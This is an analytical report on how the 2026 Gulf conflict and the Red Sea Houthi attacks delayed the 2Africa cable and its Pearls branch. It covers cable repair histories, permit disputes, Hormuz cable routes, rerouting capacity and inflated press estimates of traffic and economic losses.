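The claim was partly true. Mauldin had told Bloomberg in March that cable ships would not work in areas of active fighting, so repairs in the Gulf were already close to impossible. The fee demand added to owners' worries because Iran also wanted foreign operators to obtain its permits. If Iran enforced this, repairs or new installations could remain blocked in some waters even after the fighting stopped. But the demand came too late to have caused the halt in March.

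### From the June agreement to December

Work did not resume after the June agreement, although ships were returning to the strait. MarineLink reported 25 commercial crossings on 18 June, the most in one day for two months. In a Financial Times report published after the agreement, Mauldin still said that all cable projects in the Gulf and the strait were "delayed indefinitely". Sher described resignation in the industry and saw "no light at the end of the tunnel". Circuit's *Middle East cable delays threaten region’s digital hub ambitions*, a short notice of the same report, also said that the delays would probably outlast the ceasefire.

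Their caution soon looked justified. When the IMO suspended its evacuation in June, only 115 of about 600 stranded ships had left the Gulf, according to UN News (2026). The DeepDraft's *Hormuz Mine-Clearance Claim Meets Seven-Vessel Traffic* (2026) reported that the IMO still counted 400 ships and 6,000 seafarers trapped at the end of August.

It is unclear whether the Ile de Batz was one of them. VesselFinder's record put it in the Gulf and shows no port call after Dammam. But the position was already 13 days old, and a ship can switch off its tracker, so the record does not prove that it stayed. No later sighting or announcement has settled the question.

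By November, ships were again under attack in the waters where ASN had been working. The 12 November bulletin from JMIC, the naval information centre for merchant ships, listed two tankers hit inside the Gulf (JMIC, 2026). Several people were hurt or killed on the Fujairah Energy. The crew of the Dominica Prosperity abandoned ship after a projectile hit its engine room off Ras al-Khaimah in the UAE. The centre rated the regional threat "severe".

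Oil exports held up much better than the cable project. In November they were still above 80% of their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026), even though attacks stayed near October's record. A recovery in oil exports is therefore a poor guide to when cable work can restart.

Neither ASN nor the consortium appears to have announced a restart by early December, so the stations inside the strait will almost certainly miss Meta's 2026 target.

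### What has to happen before work restarts

#### A lasting calm

A restart first requires a ceasefire that lasts longer than the earlier ones. ASN would need to commit a ship for weeks or months, and in 2026 the situation repeatedly changed faster than that. An analyst quoted by Nurmamat in July warned that the renewed fighting could make future ceasefires less credible, so a contractor may want a longer quiet period than it would have in April.

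Naval protection might allow an earlier start. ICPC advises governments and the industry to work together on extra security for repair ships in a conflict, and the same could apply to a ship laying cable. The US Navy was helping about 34 ships a day through the strait in November, according to JMIC, but each needed protection only for a short trip. A cable ship would be harder to protect because it would need protection around the clock. Iran was also deliberately attacking traffic on the US-backed route, so an escort could make the ship a more attractive target.

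#### Mines, munitions and a new survey

Restarting work also requires making the seabed safe. On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that American forces had cleared Iran's mines from the internationally recognised shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz (Schuler, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Britain and France also planned to clear mines, but new attacks in July set those plans back, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026).

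Even if the shipping lanes were clear, clearance teams would need to check a strip along the whole unfinished cable route, including the shallow approaches to each station. Pearls has to leave the lanes to reach the shore, and the work disturbs the seabed. A tanker may pass safely over an unexploded missile lying in the mud, but a plough burying cable could hit it. If fighting resumed and Iran laid more mines, the teams might have to check the route again.

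Startmag's summary also lists a new seabed map among the requirements. The original survey dates from before the war, and wrecks or debris may now lie on the route. Hundreds of ships spent months stuck in a shallow sea, and JMIC was still reporting crowded anchorages in November. Their anchors may have damaged cable that ASN had already laid. An unfinished cable carries no traffic that would stop at a break, so damage could go unnoticed until engineers test the line. ASN would have to test the laid sections and repair any damage before joining them to the rest.

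#### Ships and insurance

ASN then needs a ship. If the Ile de Batz is still in the Gulf and fit to work, ASN could avoid sending a ship through the strait, but the Ile de Batz was built in 2001 and may need maintenance after a long time idle. If it has left, ASN has to send it back or find another. According to Startmag's summary, ships diverted to other projects might take many months to return.

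Competition for cable ships is strong. Investment in new cables has reached $4 billion to $5 billion a year, nearly double the level of a decade ago, according to Scientific American. A ship owner with a firm booking elsewhere is unlikely to cancel it for a job in the Gulf that might stop again.

The ship also needs insurance at a price that ASN and the consortium can accept, and they have to agree who pays. If the existing contract does not settle this, they may need to negotiate before the ship sails. Insurers will probably look at the record of attacks as well as the text of any peace agreement.

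Cable laying also depends on reliable navigation. Schuler's report on The Swedish Club mentioned persistent interference with navigation systems, which is a more serious problem for a cable ship than for a tanker. A cable ship's crew has to follow a surveyed line closely and hold the ship still while joining cable sections, usually with the help of satellite positioning. False or missing signals could put the cable in the wrong place.

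#### Permits

Some permits may need renewal, because governments often grant them for a limited period or for a particular ship. Sheryl Ong of Global Marine, a British cable-ship company, told Scientific American that permission to enter a country's waters can take a month or more. Pearls lands in five countries inside the strait, and a ship arriving from outside would normally pass through Omani waters as well. Governments could also add security checks.

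If Iran insisted on approving cable work near its waters, the owners might have to either seek its permission, which could conflict with sanctions, or change the route. A new route would mean more surveying and perhaps new permits from other countries.

#### How long this could take

Some of these steps can overlap. The owners can renew permits and negotiate insurance while navies clear mines. But a survey ship is unlikely to enter an area before it is safe, and ASN cannot plan the remaining work properly until it has the survey results. It must then finish laying the cable, connect the stations and test the system. Even if a durable peace began in January 2027, the stations inside the strait would be unlikely to enter service before the second half of that year, and a shortage of ships could easily delay them until 2028.

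Work on the part of Pearls outside the strait could go ahead sooner, at least off Karachi and Mumbai. In its November bulletin, JMIC reported no confirmed attacks in the Arabian Sea over the previous four days, and commercial ships were sailing there without significant disruption. Work at Kalba and Barka would be harder because they lie on the Gulf of Oman, where the US Navy was enforcing its blockade. It is not known whether ASN's notices cover these waters or only the Gulf.

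## The Red Sea section of 2Africa, unfinished since the Houthi attacks

The Gulf is the second place where conflict has held up 2Africa, after the southern Red Sea, where the Houthis began attacking ships in November 2023. Three years later, neither Meta nor its partners seem to have set a date for finishing the cable there.

### Why Meta left the gap

Meta did not mention the gap when it declared the core of the system complete in November 2025. When Bloomberg asked about it, a spokesperson blamed a "range of operational factors, regulatory concerns, and geopolitical risk" (Bloomberg, via Insurance Journal, 2025). The company did not say how much each mattered. Four other cables, India-Europe-Xpress, Sea-Me-We 6, Africa-1 and Google's Blue-Raman, were also late in the Red Sea, so the cause was probably not specific to 2Africa.

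The attacks probably caused the original delay. The consortium had aimed to open the system in 2024, so crews would have been finishing the route at about the time the Houthis started firing on ships, which gave cable ships good reason to stay away.

Even if the attacks ended for good, permits would remain an obstacle. Yemen's internationally recognised government and the Houthis, who hold the capital, Sanaa, and much of the Red Sea coast, both claim the right to approve cable work. The United States lists the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, so a company that deals with them risks breaking sanctions. In late 2025 some companies with cables in the area were considering asking the US Treasury for an exemption so they could negotiate directly with the Houthis. They were also thinking of asking NATO for help, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, presumably because they still considered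 the area dangerous.

By spring 2026 the permits may have become the larger problem. In April the naval bulletin for merchant ships rated the threat at the Bab al-Mandeb as only moderate, but work on the cable did not resume. This does not prove that permits were the obstacle, because a contractor could reasonably have doubted that the calm would last while Iran, the Houthis' ally, was at war. The repair of other cables nearby is better evidence.

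### How an abandoned ship cut three cables in 2024

In February 2024 Houthi missiles hit the Rubymar, a British-owned cargo ship carrying more than 41,000 tons of fertiliser. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned the ship. It drifted, dragging its anchor along the seabed, and sank on 2 March. The Seacom, AAE-1 and Europe India Gateway (EIG) cables failed on 24 February in the area where the ship was drifting.

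In *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, Doug Madory, director of internet analysis at the network-monitoring company Kentik, worked out the timing of the cuts from the networks that lost service. East African networks that used Seacom lost a supplier at 09:46 UTC, and networks along AAE-1's route to Asia followed at about 09:51. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a later study of internet resilience, replayed that day's data and reports in its appendix that no cables failed within 60 seconds of each other. Both findings fit a single anchor crossing one cable after another.

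In March 2024, Madory called the ship's anchor the leading theory for the cable damage, and Mauldin now treats it as the established cause. The Houthi authorities denied cutting the cables. Their attack on the ship led to the damage, though they may not have intended it.

EIG had been out of service since early December, so only two of the three cables were working when the anchor damaged them. Connectivity dropped in Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and Mozambique. One network used by Equity Bank in Tanzania lost an upstream route when Seacom failed and another when AAE-1 failed minutes later. Some routes as far away as Vietnam also disappeared. Other operators switched suppliers, and Djibouti Telecom reconnected to its usual supplier within hours over a different cable.

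Prenesh Padayachee of Seacom expected the ships to need only about a week to reach the cables and two days to fix each one, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The wreck lay about 1 km from Seacom's cable and could have shifted onto the repaired section. But before work could start, e-Marine, which had the repair contract, needed permission to enter Yemeni waters.

In May the recognised government approved repairs to Seacom and EIG but refused a permit for AAE-1 because of a dispute over who should represent TeleYemen in the AAE-1 consortium. TeleYemen, the national telecoms company, has one branch in government-held Aden and another in Houthi-held Sanaa. The government wanted a representative from Aden, and the consortium did not agree. The Aden branch demanded a £10 million bank guarantee from e-Marine that it would not repair AAE-1 while fixing the other two cables, but the cabinet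 decided this was unnecessary. The Houthis had said that only they could give permission.

AAE-1 was nevertheless restored first, in mid-July. TechCentral reported that e-Marine's ship Niwa had repaired it after months of talks with both authorities, but that it was unclear how the consortium had obtained a permit. The Niwa stayed to fix the other two cables. The Houthi-run ministries later said that all three repairs were complete and that their maritime authority had issued the permits, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Subsea cable repairs in Houthi-controlled waters in the Red Sea completed*. According to Mauldin, the whole episode lasted six months.

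### The cuts of September 2025

Sea-Me-We 4, IMEWE and FALCON broke on 6 September 2025, and EIG broke again. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reported that the Houthis denied involvement.

A commercial ship dragging its anchor probably cut the cables. ICPC's early analysis supported this explanation, and Madory had the same working assumption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Commercial Shipping Likely Cut Red Sea Cables That Disrupted Internet Access*. Dragged anchors cause about 60 faults a year worldwide. Madory later mentioned a suspected ship in a podcast from Kentik (2025) but did not name it. Nobody seems to have published proof, but there is no good evidence of an attack either.

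Most data still got through. Hicks found in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* that long-distance traffic, such as that between Amazon's cloud and Europe, took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer but lost almost no data. Connections through the Saudi city of Jeddah were slower and also lost data, which affected users in Riyadh and traffic between Dubai and India.

Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers about delays. The next day it said that the issues were resolved and that it was rerouting traffic, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025). Kentik measured slower connections at every cloud provider it tracked, but the others had not said anything, and news coverage gave the impression that the problem was specific to Microsoft.

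Madory also said the newest and largest cables on the route had survived. The UAE and India had noticeable trouble, but he heard little about problems in East Africa. The Emirati operator du lost some of its suppliers and within a few hours arranged service from Gulf Bridge International, which has a land route through Iraq to Turkey. Madory assumed this took frantic phone calls and probably some money.

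Repairs to three of the four cables took five months, and the fourth was still out of service on 13 March 2026, according to Mauldin, who did not name it. No operator seems to have announced its return since, so its current status is unclear.

The exact location of the damage is also uncertain. Pakistan's main telecoms company said two of the cables had failed near Jeddah, where repairs should not have needed Yemeni permits. But Mauldin discusses the cuts as part of the problems off Yemen, where permit restrictions delayed repairs. A break further south could also have disrupted traffic through Jeddah, so at least some of the damage was probably in or near Yemeni waters.

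### Which account of the 2025 damage is right

Bloomberg's March 2026 story about the Gulf gave a different date and cause for the cable damage. The version in Gulf Times blamed "Houthi strikes in early 2025" and said the cables were repaired only within the previous four months. Bloomberg attributed this to Mauldin, whose own article from the same week gives the date as September 2025.

The recent repairs that Bloomberg described were almost certainly for the September 2025 cuts. Five months after 6 September is early February 2026, which fits Bloomberg's account. Two cables also had faults in the Red Sea during the previous winter, but a timeline in Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* (2025) shows both working again by early April 2025, nearly a year before Bloomberg's story.

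Bloomberg was probably also wrong about the strikes. It may have confused the 2025 cuts with the cable damage linked to the Rubymar. In the same story, a consultant says the anchor of a missile-hit ship damaged cables "last year", which would be 2025, but the Rubymar sank in 2024.

### How much of the delay came from permits

Red Sea repairs have varied a great deal in length:

| Cables | Damaged | Back in service | Time out of service |
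|---|---|---|---|
| Seacom, AAE-1, EIG | 24 February 2024 | AAE-1 in mid-July 2024, the others later | Up to about 6 months (longer for EIG, already down) |
| AAE-1 | December 2024 | 7 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| PEACE | 4 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Sea-Me-We 4, IMEWE, FALCON, EIG | 6 September 2025 | Three by about February 2026 | About 5 months for three; unclear for the fourth |

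The 2024 case is the best documented. Padayachee estimated that sailing to the site and fixing three cables would take about 13 days, which leaves well over five months of waiting.

At least the first two months of this period passed before the recognised government approved any of the repairs. Some of that wait was normal, since the worldwide average for a repair is about six weeks. The remaining three months or so are harder to attribute to particular causes. The companies still needed the Houthis' consent, AAE-1 still had its dispute with the government, and the Houthis were stepping up their attacks, having recently sunk a coal ship with a drone boat. e-Marine still sent the Niwa, so the danger alone did not keep the ship away. The danger may have delayed the work, since the Niwa suspended an earlier attempt in the same month that it finished, for reasons that Data Center Dynamics did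 not give.

A Houthi permit also served as protection, because the Houthis were the ones firing at ships. Madory quotes a Houthi minister who said the permits were "out of concern for (the ships') safety". Waiting for that permit was therefore both a permit delay and a security delay. Of the six months, roughly two were due to the government's permits, two weeks to the work itself, and the rest to a mixture of causes that nobody can separate using the public record.

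Less is known about the five months in 2025 and 2026. TeleGeography's *Transport Networks in 2026* emphasises that the conflict in Yemen had made permits extremely difficult to get. An industry blog, *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026), reported that the Houthis had been negotiating with Oman and its telecoms company Omantel over a long-term promise not to target repair ships. According to the blog, the talks collapsed after an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister. If this is right, safety was still a serious concern, but a single blog is weak evidence.

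The three-week repair of PEACE shows that work in the Red Sea is not always slow. Gulf News credited the speed to an efficient response. The break was 1,450 km from the cable's landing in Egypt, and the crew may not have needed Yemen's permission.

Danger probably matters more for the missing section of 2Africa than it did for these repairs. A crew that needs two days at each cable can work during a short truce or under a local promise of safety. Laying a new section takes much longer, and the owners would need the truce or promise to last the whole time.

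### Did the 2024 damage cost $3.5 billion?

The law firm Steptoe estimates the economic impact of the 2024 cuts at $3.5 billion. It gives no source or method, so the figure can only be checked against other numbers.

Most of it cannot be costs to the cable industry. TeleGeography valued the roughly 15 undersea cables that entered service worldwide in 2025 at about $3.2 billion in total, and damage to three cables would have had to cost more than that. Renting replacement capacity is also far cheaper. The blog on African cables reported prices above $40,000 a month for a 100-gigabit link on East African routes in early 2026. At $40,000, replacing 10 Tbit/s for six months would cost $24 million.

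The estimate must therefore consist mainly of losses in the wider economy, such as missed sales and slower work. Over six months it comes to about $19 million a day, spread across many countries in Asia, Africa and Europe. A loss of that size is possible but would be very hard to detect. The worst disruption was also brief. Eleven of the 14 cables in the Red Sea were still available, according to TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults*, and operators could send data around the Cape of Good Hope or east through Asia and the United States. Steptoe itself says no country was completely cut off.

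Even the amount of affected traffic is disputed. HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong internet provider, estimated that the three cables carried about 25% of traffic in the region. RETN, another network provider, later put the share of Europe–Asia traffic affected at up to 70%, according to Total Telecom's *Submarine cable damage in the Red Sea severely underestimated*. RETN relied on its own network and customer reports, which may not be typical, and used the figure to argue for building more routes. The two companies also measured somewhat different things. Using RETN's figure instead of HGC's could nearly triple an estimate of economic losses based on traffic.

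The $3.5 billion estimate is best treated as a guess. The direct cost to operators was probably tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody has shown how much their customers lost.

### What the gap means for WIOCC and East Africa

WIOCC, one of 2Africa's owners, has paid for capacity in the Red Sea that it cannot use because that section of the cable is unfinished. Sher, its chief operating officer, called this a "massive investment", according to Startmag's summary of the June 2026 Financial Times report. Startmag links the loss to the 2024 cuts, but those affected other cables.

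Mauldin told Bloomberg in 2025 that the owners of delayed cables were earning nothing from these routes and also had to buy capacity on other cables to meet demand. The owner of Aqua Comms, an Irish cable firm with an interest in 2Africa, sold the firm at a discount in January 2025 and cited the "indefinite delay" in the Red Sea as one reason, according to Insurance Journal.

East African traffic can still reach Europe through the Red Sea on older cables. It can also go around the Cape and up the west coast of Africa, a route that 2Africa has improved. Meta calls the cable the first to join East and West Africa in one continuous system, and says crews buried it 50% deeper than earlier cables. The detour adds a little over 20 milliseconds each way between Mombasa and London.

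Cables on the southern route have also failed. On 14 March 2024, less than three weeks after the Red Sea cuts, four cables broke off Côte d'Ivoire. *Disjoint in Name Only* lists failures of Seacom and another East African cable, EASSy, near Mtunzini in South Africa on 12 May. The Niwa had not yet repaired Seacom in the Red Sea, so that cable was broken at both ends of its African route.

2Africa makes another failure of the older Red Sea cables less damaging, because East African operators now have an additional large cable to the south. But until its owners finish the Red Sea section, 2Africa can take over from those cables only by the longer route around Africa. WIOCC is also considering routes across the African mainland, which would avoid the Red Sea but need cooperation from several governments.

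## The cables already working in the Strait of Hormuz

Until Pearls opens, the countries inside the Gulf depend on older cables for their undersea connections to the rest of the world. ICPC counts five active "system segments" in the Strait of Hormuz. bne IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint* names four systems:

| System | Owner | Landings in and near the Gulf | Where it leads |
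|---|---|---|---|
| AAE-1 (Gulf branch only) | A consortium of telecoms companies | Qatar | Joins a trunk between Hong Kong and Europe |
| FALCON | GCX, a cable company | Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Oman, Iran | India and Egypt |
| Gulf Bridge International | A company of the same name, with Gulf owners | Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Oman, Iraq, Iran | India |
| TGN-Gulf | Tata Communications of India | Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Oman | India |

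Information on where the cables land comes mostly from NoonPost and from Al Habtoor Research Centre's *What If* (2026), which studies a possible Iranian attack on the cables.

It is unclear which cable is the fifth. Steptoe and a blog post by the software company FastNetMon, *The Strait of Hormuz & Beyond* (2026), both name Sea-Me-We 5. But Al Habtoor Research Centre lists that cable as landing in the UAE at Fujairah, outside the strait, and lists no landing inside it. ICPC may instead have counted one system twice, possibly FALCON, which forms a loop and so may have two segments passing through the strait.

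Some lists are longer because they include unfinished cables or cables that serve the region without entering the Gulf. In October an IRGC official spoke of seven major cables beneath the strait, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). The number may come from an April report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which, according to The Jerusalem Post, said that at least seven major cables serve the Gulf states. A cable can serve a Gulf state without crossing the strait, for example by landing at Fujairah.

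### Why the cables run through Omani waters

A country's waters extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from its coast. The strait is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, which leaves no international water between Iran and Oman, so cable owners need permits from one government or the other. According to Mauldin, they all chose Oman because of long-standing problems with Iran.

As a result, the cables run close together. A telecoms company that buys capacity on two of them in case one fails gets less protection than it might expect, because a single dragging anchor could cut both, as happened in the Red Sea in 2024.

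Steptoe and Windward, which cites CNN, say that FALCON and Gulf Bridge pass through Iranian territorial waters. Despite the apparent contradiction, this account and Mauldin's can both be right, because the two systems also have landings in Iran. One of FALCON's stations is at Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian side of the strait, so a branch has to cross Iran's waters to reach it even if the main line stays on the Omani side. FALCON and Gulf Bridge are almost certainly the "two cables landing in Iran" that ICPC mentions.

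Disputed islands could also explain part of the difference. Iran holds Abu Musa, inside the Gulf, but the UAE claims it, so the two countries would disagree about whose waters a cable near the island crosses. The owners keep the exact routes confidential, which makes it hard to check how close any cable comes to the island.

### How much of the world's data uses the strait

TeleGeography estimates that less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through Hormuz. International bandwidth is the capacity of all connections between countries, including short ones such as those between France and Germany.

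The share is small because undersea cables enter the Gulf only to serve the countries there, and data between Europe and Asia does not need to pass through it. On AAE-1, for example, this data bypasses the Gulf branch by staying on the trunk, according to Arab News' *Hormuz submarine cables face Iran threat* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the region's largest economies, also bring most of their undersea capacity ashore outside the strait.

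Press reports often give much higher figures. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Push for Fees on the World's Internet Cables* says the strait carries roughly 20% of the world's data and financial traffic, but gives no source. This is probably a figure for the Red Sea, which carries 17 to 20% of global internet traffic according to Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries*.

Al Habtoor Research Centre also seems to have confused the Strait of Hormuz with the Red Sea. It puts 17 cables and nearly 30% of international internet traffic in Hormuz, while Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) places the 17 cables in the Red Sea. ICPC says that some figures in the press describe the wider region, including the Red Sea. Energy statistics may have added to the confusion, since the strait carries about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas.

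The Jerusalem Post's account of the Tasnim report puts the share of global internet traffic running through cables in the strait even higher, at more than 97%. All the world's undersea cables together carry roughly that share of intercontinental data.

### How much uses the Red Sea

The Red Sea matters much more to the rest of the world, but the usual figures are hard to compare. Steptoe says about 17% of global data traffic and 90% of communications between Europe and Asia pass through the Bab al-Mandeb. In The Straits Times, Mauldin puts the Red Sea's share at about 3% of global international demand and about 10% of traffic between regions.

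The 90% and 10% figures are compatible. The 90% is a share of data between Europe and Asia only, while the 10% is a share of all traffic between the world's regions, including the large flows across the Atlantic and the Pacific. If Europe–Asia data made up a tenth of all traffic between regions, and 90% of that data went through the Red Sea, Europe–Asia data on the Red Sea route would be 9% of the total. Data to and from East Africa and the Middle East could account for the remaining 1%.

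Mauldin's 3% figure is lower because international demand also includes connections between countries in the same region. If he measured both figures the same way, about 30% of international demand is between regions.

The 17% figure is much harder to defend. It is more than five times Mauldin's figure for international demand, and "global data traffic" should also include domestic data, which would make the Red Sea's share smaller. Steptoe gives no source. The number could be out of date, or someone may have confused the 17 cables with 17% of traffic. Mauldin's figures are a better guide because TeleGeography tracks capacity and demand on these routes, although outsiders cannot easily check its calculations.

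### What each Gulf country would have left

Mauldin says that no Gulf state depends entirely on undersea cables, but warns that the land routes may not have enough capacity to replace them. Steptoe goes further and says that a disruption in the strait would "effectively cut off some Gulf countries from internet access". That could happen if the land links also failed or became so congested that they were barely usable. Otherwise, internet service is more likely to become very slow than to stop completely.

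**Kuwait** uses the FALCON and Gulf Bridge submarine cables and has land links to Saudi Arabia and Iraq. If every cable in the strait failed, Kuwait could send data west to the Saudi cables on the Red Sea or north through Iraq and Turkey to Europe. The northern route avoids both Hormuz and the Red Sea, but Bahrain and Qatar can reach it only through a neighbour.

**Bahrain** uses the FALCON, Gulf Bridge and TGN-Gulf cables. Its land route to the rest of the world goes through Saudi Arabia, so losing the cables in the strait would leave the island heavily dependent on that country. This matters particularly for Bahrain's banks, which need reliable connections for payments abroad.

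**Qatar** has the most undersea systems of the three because it also has the Gulf branch of AAE-1. Arab News says a disruption to this branch would especially affect Qatar. Qatar's only land border is with Saudi Arabia, which closed it to people and goods from 2017 to 2021 during a political dispute. Qatar therefore has reason to want more than one route out, but if all the cables in the strait failed, it would have few good alternatives.

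The UAE is in a stronger position because many of its cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman. Overland cables connect Fujairah to Dubai and Abu Dhabi, so both cities could keep using undersea cables that don't pass through Hormuz. The UAE also has connections to its neighbours. In *Iran war*, Varghese expects damage to the cables to cause slower speeds rather than a widespread outage.

One of the newer connections runs from Oman to a data centre in Dubai. Al Habtoor Research Centre describes it as a 275 km undersea cable. That is too short to go from Muscat around the Musandam Peninsula, so the cable presumably comes ashore on the UAE's east coast and continues overland to Dubai.

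**Saudi Arabia** would lose the least, because most of its international capacity comes ashore on the Red Sea. Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that the Eastern Province, the centre of the oil industry, depends heavily on Gulf cables. But a national fibre network connects the province to the Red Sea coast, so a failure in Hormuz should not isolate it. Companies in the province might still have slower connections to India and the other Gulf states.

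The sections of cable inside the Gulf might also remain useful. If the only breaks were in the strait, FALCON or Gulf Bridge could perhaps still carry data from Qatar to the UAE, and the data could then continue by land to Fujairah. This would depend on whether the stations inside the Gulf could still power the cable.

All these plans would be much less effective if the Red Sea cables failed at the same time. The Saudi route to Europe leads to Jeddah, and many of the cables that land at Fujairah also run through the Red Sea. Operators could still send data east to Asia and the United States, or around Africa, but they would compete for the same capacity. In March, Madory told journalists that closing both waterways at once would be "a globally disruptive event", according to RBC-Ukraine. Most of the global effect would come from the Red Sea.

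### How much the land routes can carry

One existing land network, MEETS, runs about 1,400 km along the electricity grid that connects Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE. FastNetMon says the fibres sit inside a protective wire at the top of the pylons. This keeps them away from the diggers that often damage buried cables, but an attack on the electricity grid could also cut data connections.

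The Regional Cable Network (RCN) runs roughly 5,000 km from Fujairah through Riyadh to Amman in Jordan. Al Habtoor Research Centre gives its initial capacity as 1.2 Tbit/s, about 6% of what a single fibre pair can carry on 2Africa's western trunk. The owners may have increased the capacity since.

Al Habtoor Research Centre says land cables cannot match undersea ones, but Steptoe says a land cable can hold about 144 fibre pairs, compared with 16 to 24 in a modern undersea cable. Steptoe is counting fibres, while Al Habtoor seems to be describing the traffic that land cables are equipped to carry. Land cables can hold more fibres partly because their amplifiers can use local electricity. But a fibre carries nothing without equipment at each end, and operators have little reason to pay for equipment they need only in an emergency.

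The land routes could therefore provide more capacity than they do now. An operator with spare fibre could expand a link by adding equipment, perhaps within days if it has the parts in stock. Ordering parts or building a missing section would take much longer.

### An example of rerouting

Each Gulf operator's available capacity on each route is not public, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a country needs 3 Tbit/s for international traffic at its evening peak. It has four cables through the strait, each with 0.8 Tbit/s of working capacity, and land links that can carry another 1.5 Tbit/s.

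| Cables that fail | Capacity left | Shortage in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 Tbit/s | None |
| One | 3.9 Tbit/s | None |
| Two | 3.1 Tbit/s | None |
| Three | 2.3 Tbit/s | 0.7 Tbit/s (23% of demand) |
| Four | 1.5 Tbit/s | 1.5 Tbit/s (50% of demand) |

Most people would not notice the first two failures. The third would cause a serious shortage, and the fourth would leave capacity for only half the evening traffic. Late at night, when demand might fall to 1.5 Tbit/s, the land links could carry all the traffic.

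The country could also reduce the shortage. Internet companies keep copies of popular videos on local servers, so viewers do not always need an international connection. Operators could give priority to banks, hospitals and emergency services. If the land links had spare fibre, four new 400 Gbit/s channels would add 1.6 Tbit/s, just enough to meet the evening demand.

In practice, the capacity would be harder to share. One company might own most of the spare land capacity while another has lost all its cables. The two companies would have to agree on a price and connect their networks, unless they had already done so.

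Rerouting is partly automatic. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. When a cable fails, routers drop the routes that depend on it and switch to another if they have one. But BGP does not normally check whether the new route has enough capacity, so too much traffic can end up on one link. It also cannot create a connection that nobody has arranged, which is why the Emirati operator du had to find a new supplier in September 2025 even though a land route through Iraq already existed.

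### Has the war damaged a Gulf cable?

There seems to be no public report of damage to a working Gulf cable in 2026. At the end of April, Reuters reported that the conflict had so far spared undersea cables. The October Reuters story in The Straits Times discussed Iranian plans to attack the cables but mentioned no earlier damage. It probably would have mentioned the failure of a major cable.

This is good evidence against a large failure but weaker evidence against a small one. ICPC says that most cable damage does not interrupt service because operators reroute the traffic immediately, and many incidents never become public. So an anchor could have damaged a Gulf cable without customers noticing.

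The cables in the Strait of Hormuz kept working after ships stopped using it normally, but some articles made the situation sound worse than it was. Capacity wrote in March that the war had closed both of the world's critical chokepoints for data. FastNetMon wrote in April that TGN-Gulf was reportedly full and that Sea-Me-We 5 was probably running below its normal capacity because of old faults in the Red Sea. It gave no measurements for either cable.

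Internet measurements can help to detect a cut, but a fall in traffic is not enough on its own. Cloudflare Radar, a service from the internet company Cloudflare, tracks traffic by country, while Kentik can also measure delays and the loss of routes between networks. In 2026 traffic in the region could have fallen for several reasons that had nothing to do with undersea cables:

- Iran's government imposed a long internet blackout, which could reduce traffic sharply even with every cable intact.
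- The strikes on Amazon's data centres could make websites and apps unavailable although users still had a working connection.
- Power cuts could take homes, offices and mobile masts offline.

When a cable is cut, several networks that use it usually lose routes at almost the same time, and data takes longer to reach certain places. Kentik recorded such delays after the Red Sea cuts in September 2025. A similar pattern on routes in and out of Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait would be much stronger evidence of a Gulf cable failure than a drop in traffic from Iran.

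Madory was warning about what could happen if cables in both waterways failed, not describing what happened in 2026.

### Why repairs are the weak point

When Mauldin checked in March, the repair company e-Marine had five ships, but only one was inside the Gulf. The others were in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Scientific American later reported that the Gulf still had only one repair ship.

A single repair ship is enough when faults are rare and waters are safe. But if an anchor cut five cables at once and each repair took two days, work on the last cable would start at least eight days after work on the first. This assumes that the ship has enough spare cable, already has permits, does not break down and is not attacked.

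Even a ship inside the Gulf might not be able to reach the damage safely. It could perhaps work off Kuwait during a quiet period, but a repair in the strait would mean staying near the Omani coast, where most attacks on ships have taken place. e-Marine could send another ship from the Gulf of Oman to repair a break near the eastern end of the strait, but the crew would face much the same danger.

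Slow repairs also make ordinary accidents more serious. In the example above, the country can lose two cables without a shortage. Normally, crews would repair the first cable before another failed. If they cannot work for six months, three failures in that time would cause a shortage, even if they were months apart. Mauldin considers the inability to make timely repairs the most acute near-term risk, ahead of the delay to new cables.

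New cable faults in the Gulf could leave a country without those cables for many months, but crews could repair them once conditions improved. Windward's warning in May that new faults "could now become permanent" (The National, 2026) was therefore exaggerated. Windward also called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia (The National, 2026), which is wrong because Europe–Asia cables do not use the strait.

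Replacing the Gulf ship or sending help would not be easy. Fewer than 20 of the world's roughly 60 cable ships do only repairs, according to Scientific American. Nearly two thirds of maintenance ships will be near the end of their working lives by 2040. Many recent additions are second-hand ships from other industries, including oil and gas. Constable, the cable consultant, says the industry invests heavily in new cables but spends almost nothing on ships to maintain them.

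Better use of the existing fleet would help somewhat. Constable says that a couple of repair ships in the Pacific carry out only two repairs a year and are otherwise on standby. But their customers pay to have a ship nearby when a cable fails, so they might not agree to send it to the Gulf. More ships would also not solve the safety problem.

### Would a cut cost India $920 million a day?

Steptoe says an Emirati research centre, which it does not name, estimated that a 24-hour halt in service to India because of damaged cables in Hormuz could cost the country's internet services sector $920 million. The estimate is almost certainly far too high.

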